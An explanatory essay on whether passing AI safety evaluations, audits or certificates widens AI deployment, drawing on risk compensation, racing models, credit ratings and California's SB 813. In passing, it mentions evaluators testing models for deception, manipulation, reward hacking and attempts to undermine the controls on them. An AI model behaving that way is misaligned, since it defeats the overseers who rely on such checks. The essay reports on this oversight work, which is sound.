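# When Passing a Safety Evaluation Becomes a Licence to Deploy AI More Widely

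## What evaluations, audits, certificates and licences are

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or review of whether the system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers evaluate their own products, and outside researchers, commercial auditors and government institutes also run evaluations. A good result can change where people use the system. A hospital that had refused the software may accept it, and a developer that has fixed a known flaw may gain buyers who rejected the earlier version. Supporters of testing see this as one of its benefits, while critics worry that a pass can lead people to accept a system more than the test justifies.

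"Pass" can refer to several different acts, which an invented example can help distinguish. A company sells a triage tool that reads the notes of patients arriving at an emergency department and ranks them by how urgently they need a doctor. A university team with no stake in the company runs the tool on 10,000 old cases with known outcomes. The tool puts 470 of the 500 patients who turned out to be critically ill, or 94 per cent, in its most urgent category. Newspapers report that the tool has passed an independent test.

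The team measured something, so its work is an evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the term broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The team is responsible for its method and its number, but it has not said that 94 per cent is good enough, because somebody would first have to decide how many missed patients a hospital can tolerate. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors of the most capable AI models seldom write down what would count as passing or failing.

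An audit checks a system or organisation against a stated claim or standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. Suppose the company had advertised that its tool catches at least 90 per cent of critical cases in every age group. An audit firm could obtain the company's records, recalculate the figures by age, ask how the company chose its cases, and report whether the claim holds. The university team only had to report a measurement, but an auditor must also judge whether the claim or standard is met. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications policy agency, states that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it.

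An audit is less credible the more the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. As of January 2026, neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

A certification body formally states that the tool meets a standard, such as a rule that triage software must catch 90 per cent of critical cases among adults. Most people who rely on the certificate will never see the evidence behind it, so the certifier is vouching for the tool in its own name. The certificate covers one version of the tool and one standard, and it is only as good as that standard. In a comment that NTIA printed, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, complained that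 certifications generally establish only whether a developer followed a promised set of guidelines, which the developer or an industry body has typically written. The company may also update its tool a week after the certifier signs. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues favour "live" certification, under which a certificate is downgraded or sent back for review once the assumptions behind it stop holding.

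Even after all this, the hospital may still need a licence to use the tool, meaning permission to do what would otherwise be forbidden. A regulator that authorises the tool accepts the remaining risk on the public's behalf, for certain patients and under certain conditions. To make that judgement, the regulator needs facts that an accuracy test does not provide, such as how long patients wait today and how often tired nurses misjudge them. This is a licence in the legal sense, but a test result can also act as a licence in a practical sense. If the hospital's managers had refused the tool because they doubted it, and they change their minds because of the 94 per cent result, the result has removed a barrier even though no official has permitted anything. Some laws connect the two senses by attaching permission or protection to a private certificate.

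The same people can perform more than one of these acts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a common procedure among them. A company's internal team first tests whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the company itself adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release.

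### Who does the testing

Evaluators differ in their relation to the developer, and AI offers a current example of each main kind.

Evaluation most often starts with testing by the developer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models internally for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Its staff know the models better than any outside tester could, but they work for the company that wants to release those models.

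Outside contractors do much of the conventional security work. Brundage and colleagues report that some leading AI developers hire auditors for SOC 2, a standard type of report on how a service company protects the data it holds. The methods for this kind of audit are well established, but checks for hazards specific to AI, such as the theft of a trained model, are much less developed, so a developer with a clean security report may not have been checked for them.

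Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is an example of an outside assessor that works without a fee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 2026, describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff work on OpenAI's premises and review the company's internal evaluations. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and desks. The published terms do not require any release to wait for Transluce's findings.

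The project is part of a larger programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other participants, whose tasks show how widely the work of "outside assessors" can vary. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Their work has the form of an audit because it starts from claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to undermine those controls. METR, a non-profit evaluator, will search a large training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, so its task is closer to open-ended evaluation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat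 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. That is a commentator's impression, not evidence of payment, but it reflects a real difference between an outsider who helps the developer improve a model and one who reports on the model to the public.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics object that the assessors' access is too narrow, and OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. However, Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. That standard covers only those conditions and does not set how safe a model has to be.

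Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, would instead distinguish mainly between generating facts and analysing evidence. Testing a model for dangerous skills generates facts, while judging whether the conclusion of a company's risk report follows from its evidence is analysis. METR has done both. Buck finds it odd that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often fail to separate the two, because they require different skills and most of the important facts will probably come from the company anyway. The objection has force because an outsider can confirm that a company's reasoning is sound without checking the measurements it relies on.

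Government bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have examined models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues recount, found safety problems that the developers then addressed. The British institute's test is not a licence, although people easily mistake government tests for licences. Developers are free to decline it, so they do not need its result to release a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. For Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, it was the second such refusal within a month.

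### Why a use is closed

A use is closed to an AI system when something prevents the system from being used that way. There are five common reasons for this, and a test result is much more relevant to some than to others.

| Reason | How it might stop the triage tool | What a test result can do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The regulator has authorised the tool for adults only, so a children's hospital may not use it | Nothing directly, unless the law makes permission depend on such evidence |
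| Liability | The hospital fears a lawsuit if the tool ranks a dying patient too low | Help the hospital show that it took reasonable care, and help an insurer judge the risk |
| Distrust | Doctors do not believe the company's own figures | A good deal, if the doctors trust the tester |
| Poor performance | The tool misses too many critical patients | Reveal the problem or show that it has gone; only a repair removes it |
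| Moral objection | Staff hold that a person should always decide who waits | Nothing, if they would object to a perfect tool as well |

Independent assessments can also help organisations with liability and insurance. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what standard of care courts will expect from organisations that adopt advanced AI. A hospital that acts reasonably today could look negligent after a death, and an independent assessment made beforehand gives it evidence that it took care. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI altogether, partly because they have so little data to set prices, and audits could supply some of that data.

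Moral objections are harder to sort than the table suggests. A nurse who says that software should not rank patients may mean that it makes too many mistakes, in which case better results should weaken the objection, or that a frightened patient is owed a human decision, in which case accuracy is irrelevant. People do not always know which they mean until someone offers them an accurate tool.

An AI tool usually goes unused for several reasons at once. If doctors distrust the triage tool and the hospital's insurer also refuses to cover it, the tool may stay switched off even after a convincing test persuades every doctor. At a hospital with a less strict insurer, the same test could lead to the tool being used within a month.

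### More use, new uses or earlier use

The question about any test is whether people use the system more, put it to new kinds of use, or start using it sooner than they would without the test. The same question applies to a reliability fix, which is a repair that makes a system fail less often or less unequally without changing what it is for.

Suppose that 40 hospitals use the triage tool two years after the university team published its figure. If 34 of them would have bought it anyway, the test led six more to buy it. If a telephone advice line also adopted the tool because of the result, and no such service would otherwise have risked it, the test led to a new kind of use. If all 40 hospitals would have bought the tool anyway, but eight months later on average, the test only brought the purchases forward, which can still matter a great deal, for better or worse, to the patients who arrive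 in those months.

The comparison is still needed even if the tool went into use after it passed, because the order of events is weak evidence that the pass led to its use. The company may have signed its contracts before the university team began. Something like this seems to have been common with advanced AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) records that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. By then a company has normally made its plans, so a pass at that point doesn't cause the release.

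One way to find out is to ask what would have happened after a bad result. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. In a slightly wider set of 211 adverse findings, they found some uptake in policy for 40 and binding action for only one.

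These figures may miss fixes that companies made quietly or without crediting the evaluator. They also cover bad results, while the question here is what good results do. Still, if a bad result would not have held a model back, a good one was not legally a licence to release it. It may have been one in practice, by reassuring customers who would otherwise have waited. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a related worry that the new programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

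A test can change the system as well as its reputation, which further complicates the comparison. A developer that expects outside testing may put more work into safeguards beforehand, and one that receives a bad report may fix the flaw before release, as happened after some of the government tests. In these cases, the product would have been worse without the test, and fewer people might have wanted it. Some of the extra use may therefore come from the improvements rather than the reassurance of a pass.

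Some cases offer better evidence. If the hospital's board recorded in its minutes, before the university team started, that it would buy the tool if it scored at least 90 per cent and refuse it otherwise, then the 94 per cent result clearly affected the decision. Comparing similar hospitals that did and did not see the result before deciding would also help. Without such records or comparisons, the claim that a test led to a use rests on a guess about what people would have done without it.

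## The argument that a passed test widens use

The worry that a good test result can end in harm rests on four premises:

1. Doubt about safety keeps some uses of a system closed.
2. A pass, or a repair of the fault behind the doubt, lowers that doubt.
3. Buyers, insurers and officials then permit more use.
4. The added use brings harm that the test did not measure.

Supporters of auditing accept the first three premises and cite them as reasons to audit more. If a safe product goes unused because nobody can tell it is safe, a credible pass helps both the seller and the people who need the product. The two sides disagree mainly about the fourth premise and whether the benefits of the added use outweigh its harms.

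### Doubt as a barrier

Weapons give some of the clearest support for the first premise. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on technology races between states, reports that major military powers had so far refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared that, without a person in control, the machines would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. The barrier is milder in business. Brundage and colleagues describe companies and government agencies that hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge its safety for themselves.

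The same paper also gives good reason to think that such hesitation is far from universal. Brundage and colleagues state that AI systems already inform decisions affecting billions of people every day, and that the rigorous auditing they propose did not exist at the end of 2025, so most users evidently did not wait for an auditor. Doubt probably prevents use mainly where a mistake has serious consequences and somebody can be blamed for it, as in hospitals, insurance and defence. It prevents few uses in the rest of the market, so a passed test can add few there.

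### What a pass does to doubt

A repair improves a system, whereas a test only provides information about it, which may be unfavourable. Suppose the managers of a hospital will buy a triage tool only if they are at least 90 per cent sure it is safe, and they are currently 60 per cent sure. Without a test they refuse. With a perfect test, there is a 60 per cent chance that the tool passes and they buy it. The managers of a second hospital are already 95 per cent sure, so they would buy the tool untested. A test can only change their decision if the tool fails, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Testing therefore tends to increase use among cautious buyers and reduce it among confident ones, and its overall effect depends on how many there are of each.

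Real tests make errors, which weakens the second premise further. If the test passes every safe tool but also one unsafe tool in five, a pass raises the first hospital's confidence from 60 to only 88 per cent, and its managers should still refuse. To work this out, they would need the test's error rate, which nobody knows for a new certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that new certifications begin as claims and gain credibility only through repeated scrutiny. Buyers who understand this will discount a new certificate, but others may trust it too much.

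### Procurement, insurance and certificates

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for the third premise. They argue that credible audits "unlock" wider adoption through several channels. The first is procurement, or how organisations choose and buy products. At present each customer has to investigate an AI system alone, which only firms with their own experts can do well. A shared assessment would spare other firms most of that work, so adoption could spread to them. They also recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

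The other two channels are insurance and evidence of reasonable care. The authors expect two insurance markets to open, one for developers insuring their own models and one for businesses that build products on those models. The businesses could get better terms by choosing audited models, because the insurer could see a risk that was previously hidden inside the developer's system.

Aviation offers a precedent. American industry leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

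The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that employs two of the paper's many co-authors, has built a business on this reasoning. Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Kvist, the company's founder, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass should earn better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do, and that this gives companies a reason to adopt them sooner. The first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers what ElevenLabs' voice agents do when customers deploy them.

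Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says their joint product pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's data controls with quarterly AIUC-1 testing of its agents. The product is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells this kind of work. A notice from the firm presents wider use as the purpose of the certificate, describing AIUC's business as building "confidence infrastructure for AI adoption".

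An insurer's willingness to cover a product is normally evidence about the product's risk, because the insurer loses money if it has misjudged that risk. This evidence is weaker in AIUC's case. *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the security company Mindgard, points out that AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer carries, so it does not bear the full loss. The article also quotes a consultant who warns buyers that the certifier and the insurer are the same entity.

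The British government hopes for a similar effect. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out plans to support companies that test and vouch for AI systems. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the department argues that assurance "can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". The accompanying ministerial statement, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, adds that the assurance market could be worth £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035 if present barriers to adoption are overcome. Because this forecast assumes wider adoption, it is not evidence that assurance produces it.

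There seems to be some demand for certificates. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors now ask for assurance evidence and that insurers weigh it when deciding on cover. But a buyer who asks for a certificate might have bought the product without one. Brundage and colleagues argue for an effect on adoption without measuring it, as do AIUC and the government in the statements above. Measuring it would mean comparing, for example, sales of similar products with and without a certificate.

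Without such a comparison, there is reason to think the effect could be small or even negative. A pass may move customers from one product to another without adding any. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to win business from less careful rivals, who can currently make the same claims at lower cost. If a hospital switches from an unaudited triage tool to an audited one, the number of uses stays the same and the patients are probably safer. The cost of audits may even reduce use. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, which would leave fewer products for buyers who insist on a certificate. Compulsory audits can also change little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose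 scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Counting benefits and harms

Even if use does grow, the fourth premise is not enough to show that the growth is bad. A small model helps to separate the questions. Take an invented government tool that checks welfare claims for fraud, and let:

- N be the number of claims it checks in a year;
- b be the benefit of each check, compared with what would happen without the tool;
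- p be the failure rate, meaning the share of checks that wrongly stop a genuine claimant's payments;
- s be the harm done by each such failure;
- c be the harm that a check does even when its answer is right, such as the intrusion of searching a claimant's bank records.

The net value of the tool is then:

net value = N × (b − p·s − c)

At first the tool checks 1 million claims and fails in 1 per cent of them, so 10,000 people wrongly lose their payments. A repair cuts the failure rate to 0.2 per cent. Agencies that had held back now adopt the tool, and it checks 8 million claims. The number of people who wrongly lose their payments rises to 16,000, although each check is one-fifth as likely to fail. Total failures rise if use grows more than fivefold, which is the old failure rate divided by the new one.

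This arithmetic is correct, but on its own it is a weak argument against the repair, because the tool can make more mistakes while the total number falls. Suppose that, before the repair, staff checked the other 7 million claims by hand and wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of those payments, or 35,000. With the tool's 10,000, that made 45,000 mistakes, compared with 16,000 by the repaired tool. Total mistakes rise from 10,000 to 16,000 only if nobody checked the additional claims before.

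The growth may still be worthwhile. If b is £10, s is £500 and c is zero, each check before the repair brought £10 and cost £5 in expected failures, for a net value of £5 million a year. After the repair, the expected cost of failure falls to £1 a check, and 8 million checks have a net value of £72 million. The 6,000 additional failures cost £3 million, which is small beside the added benefit. More generally, if a check is worth more than it costs after the repair, every further check adds value, however many failures there are in total.

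The result changes when the tool does harm even while it works:

| Harm per check when the tool works (c) | Net value before the repair (1 million checks) | Net value after the repair (8 million checks) |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £5 million | £72 million |
| £8 | −£3 million | £8 million |
| £12 | −£7 million | −£24 million |

With c at £8, the repair turns a harmful programme into a useful one. With c at £12, it makes each check less harmful but the whole programme more than three times as harmful, and even a 2.3-fold growth in use, approximately, would have left people worse off than before. A test that establishes a failure rate of 0.2 per cent is equally accurate in all three rows, but it measures only p, so an official cannot use it to work out which row describes the tool.

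The test may also be a poor guide to p once the tool reaches new users. If c is again zero, but the 7 million new checks fall on self-employed people, whose irregular earnings make the tool fail 3 per cent of the time, each new check costs £15 in expected failures and brings in £10. The original million checks are worth £9 million, but the new ones lose £35 million. This loss comes entirely from people the first test did not cover, even though its result was accurate for the original users.

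Use may grow past the point where its net value is greatest, because the agency decides how many claims to check and keeps most of the £10, while claimants bear the failures and the intrusion. An agency that counts only its own savings will continue expanding the programme in the bottom row of the table, and a passed test makes that decision easier to defend.

### Risk compensation

The model so far assumes that a repaired system stays as safe as the repair made it. But people may respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, an effect called risk compensation. In the formula, risk compensation raises p or s again, whereas wider adoption raises N. The two effects can occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

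The best-known study concerns cars. In the 1960s the American government required them to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) compared the number of lives engineers expected these features to save with the change in the highway death rate, and found no fall in deaths that the rules could explain. Peltzman proposed that drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully, so crashes became more frequent as they became less deadly, and some of the danger moved to pedestrians and others outside the car.

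Other researchers soon disagreed. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new vehicle designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data on deaths over time, but the devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it.

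Later work on mandatory seat belt laws supports the same conclusion. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis and extended it to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, and in most versions of the analysis they did not. However, when populous states were given more weight, these deaths rose in most versions where a state had tightened a weaker law.

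Some compensation is therefore likely, but full compensation looks unusual. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests of the idea have found at least some offsetting behaviour, although they used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers respond. Peltzman has since moved some way towards his critics. In Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his original research "primitive" and said that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. On this account, the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in each case.

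The offsetting effect may be largest where people compete. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One motor racing and estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Unlike ordinary commuters, racing drivers had a reason to convert every gain in safety into speed.

### Safety advances in a technology race

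Competition between AI developers also affects how they use a safety advance. The model behind *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a developer can usually get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough therefore lets the developer either keep the same performance at lower risk or accept the old level of risk and get more performance. A developer that fears losing to a rival will be drawn to the second option, and if all developers take it, competition can cancel out the whole safety gain.

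Developers that were already reckless, by contrast, run their systems at the highest performance they can reach, so a safety advance can't lead them to push performance further and simply makes them safer. As a result, small advances help most among the least cautious developers and may achieve little among moderately cautious ones. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, adds in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that total risk can in some scenarios end up higher than it would have been without the advance. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the restrictive assumptions that the advance works at every level of performance and that one particular formula determines who wins.

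Stafford and his co-authors find an increase in risk using a different model, in which two states race to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of knowledge that may rise over time. In every round it can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A disaster is worse for a state than losing. Stafford and his co-authors call the harm from losing "enmity", since a state minds defeat more when the winner is an enemy.

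One of their worked examples has low enmity and starts with one state ahead. If the powerful version of the weapon carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, both states hold back at first, and if the one behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. Suppose engineers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent. In this example, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from under 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, because the lower risk no longer deters the states from deploying the powerful version. Once both are deploying it anyway, every further safety improvement reduces the danger. For the same reason, safety work is more likely to help between bitter enemies, who may deploy the weapon whatever its risk.

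These numbers come from chosen settings and cannot forecast a real race, but Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with more than two racers, and also when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Recent work supports parts of the reasoning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster and can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not at all if it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Its participants leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment shows that competition affects how much risk people accept, but not how they would respond to a safety improvement.

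All these models concern changes in the actual risk. A test changes only what people believe about the risk, but this could affect their choices in the same way. If both states wrongly believed the risk was 21 per cent, a sound test showing it to be 16 per cent would also lead them to deploy. A result showing that the risk was higher than they thought could keep them from deploying.

Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should give up on making weapons safer. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait to share results until the work can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers might also do more good by improving a less powerful version of the technology, so that states have a reason to choose it over the more dangerous one.

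## Laws that turn a certificate into permission or protection

Passing a safety evaluation usually makes a new use of an AI system possible by changing what buyers, insurers or officials believe about the system. But a law can attach a right or a protection to a certificate, which gives companies a reason to obtain it even when nobody learns anything from it. Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, coined the term "regulatory licence" for the value that such laws add to a certificate while he was studying credit rating agencies.

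### Credit ratings as regulatory licences

A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government, and a credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely the borrower is to repay. Grades run from AAA down to D, and those from AAA to BBB− count as "investment grade". John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, for American railway bonds. At that time an agency sold only its opinion, so that opinion had to be worth paying for.

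Regulators later wrote the grades into their rules. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces the practice to the 1930s. In 1936 the regulator of America's national banks barred them from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the agencies' manuals to identify these. More than half of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not qualify. Regulators began adding far more of these rules in the 1970s. Securities firms could count more of a bond's value towards their required capital if it had a good rating, and money market funds could buy rated debt only if it had one of the two highest short-term grades. The rules recognised only a few agencies, approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

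Partnoy explains the effect with an imaginary company that grades meat. While shoppers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate, because a grader that passes bad meat loses their trust. Suppose the government then allows shoppers to buy only meat that an approved grader has marked Grade A. Every seller now needs the mark, so the company can pass meat padded with fat and filler and keep its business as long as the government does not withdraw its approval. Officials have replaced shoppers as the main check on the grader. The grader can also charge more, because the approved list keeps rivals out.

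The same could happen with a certificate for AI. Suppose certification lets the company behind the invented triage tool earn £50,000 more because hospitals trust the certifier, and also protects the company from lawsuits that would cost it £400,000 on average. If the certifier stops testing properly and the hospitals find out, the company loses the extra £50,000 but keeps the legal protection. It would still be willing to pay £300,000 for the certificate, even though the certificate no longer provides any information about the tool.

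Other researchers reply that ratings do carry information. *The Value of Ratings* examines Moody's grades of 1909, which had no legal force and mostly reflected public information. Yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied, meaning that investors demanded a higher return to hold them. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for rated bonds, which suggests that traders worried less about trading against someone better informed. These results are consistent with Partnoy's theory, since the agency had only its reputation to sell in 1909.

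Kliger and Sarig's *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000) presents evidence that is harder for the theory to explain. It examines what happened when Moody's introduced finer grades for all its bonds at once, with no change in the borrowers' actual risk. Debt rose in value when its new grade was better than investors had expected, and fell when it was worse. Many of the rules depended on broad categories, so a finer grade within a category was probably worth little as a licence, but investors seem to have learned something from it.

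Hill (2005), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, likewise concludes that the agencies normally do a good but not outstanding job. Hill cites figures from the agency Standard & Poor's showing that 0.52 per cent of debt rated AAA defaulted over 15 years, compared with 54.38 per cent of debt rated CCC. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, counters that anybody who follows market prices and the news could produce grades that track defaults. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether ratings add anything to what investors already know, and less about whether they are accurate. On either view, the agencies clearly failed in some cases, such as that of the energy company Enron, which kept its investment grade until four days before it declared bankruptcy.

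*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2009) provides the best evidence that legal recognition itself adds value to a rating. In February 2003 the SEC approved a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, so its grades began to count under the rules. Bond yields then moved in the direction Dominion's grades implied. A grade one step better lowered a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a debt of $100 million. The effect came mainly from bonds that Dominion rated more favourably than the other agencies did. If approval had merely persuaded investors that Dominion was competent, its harsher grades should have moved prices too. The effect was also larger near the investment-grade boundary, where one step can decide whether an institution may hold a bond.

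A rating can evidently both inform investors and act as a licence, so Partnoy's claim that ratings have little or no informational value looks too strong. But even when ratings are informative, an agency has less reason to be accurate if it would keep part of its income despite inaccurate ratings.

Such licences are also hard to withdraw. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, an official inquiry called the credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" because they had given high ratings to risky mortgage-based investments. In 2010 Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Seven years later, Partnoy found that many institutions still relied on them mechanically. Bank regulators had helped banks find substitutes, but few other regulators had done the same, and the reform did not cover state or foreign rules. Partnoy presents this as a warning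 to governments considering whether to defer to private bodies in other fields.

Product safety offers a closer parallel to AI. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical goods and other products for hazards, and by the 1920s shoppers trusted its label, although it had no legal backing. The federal workplace safety regulator later named Underwriters Laboratories one of two approved testers for certain purposes, then opened the role to other laboratories. Partnoy adds that manufacturers now use the label partly because it helps protect them from liability. California's first plan for certifying AI offered much stronger protection of this kind.

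### California's SB 813

In March 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a version of SB 813 that would have created a nearly pure regulatory licence for AI. The state's Attorney General would approve private certifiers, called "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", to check whether developers had taken heightened care and followed best practice to prevent injury and damage. If a certified system later hurt somebody, its certificate would be an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

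The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, called this an "immunity shield". It would have covered businesses that use a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either company liable, and the heaviest penalty in the bill for the certifier was losing its approval. The committee also feared that businesses would avoid looking for dangers in certified products, because knowing about a danger might make the resulting harm appear intentional.

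The shield would have left injured people to bear losses that liability normally makes the company pay for. Like the welfare agency in the earlier example, the company could then have profited from uses that did more harm than good, even if the certifier had tested the product honestly.

There were also arguments for the shield. Fear of lawsuits can keep a good product off the market, and a voluntary scheme needs some reward to attract companies. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation, and they expected clear rules and trust to lead to widespread adoption. The committee agreed that independent checks were valuable but suggested that the trust they create might be a sufficient reward.

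The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, made perhaps the most telling objection to the bill, which was that a company that follows good standards can already point to them in court as evidence that it took care. The shield would have saved such a company some cost and uncertainty, but it would have changed the verdict mainly where the standards were poor or the company had been careless despite them.

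The bill also had the other feature Partnoy warns about, a short list of approved bodies. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, and the committee wrote that Fathom hoped to become one. A coalition of opponents doubted that anyone else in the country could meet the requirements. The Attorney General would have had to approve at least one applicant and could not have changed that applicant's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom could therefore have sold the protection that its own bill created, though this interest does not make its proposal wrong.

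McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection. According to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025), the version of 1 May 2025 replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had been careful until it heard evidence to the contrary. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so this would have given developers much less protection than the original defence. The presumption covered only developers, so it would not have protected a hospital that used a certified triage tool badly. The Senate's appropriations committee still held the bill back on 23 May.

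SB 813 returned in January 2026 as a plan for a state commission (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the plan as of June. The commission would set a minimum standard for complying with state law and an "advanced" standard for systems that went well beyond it. Assessors using the advanced standard would have considered whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it affects. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not master every field from health care to cybersecurity. It also thought the bill unclear about whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, binding rules.

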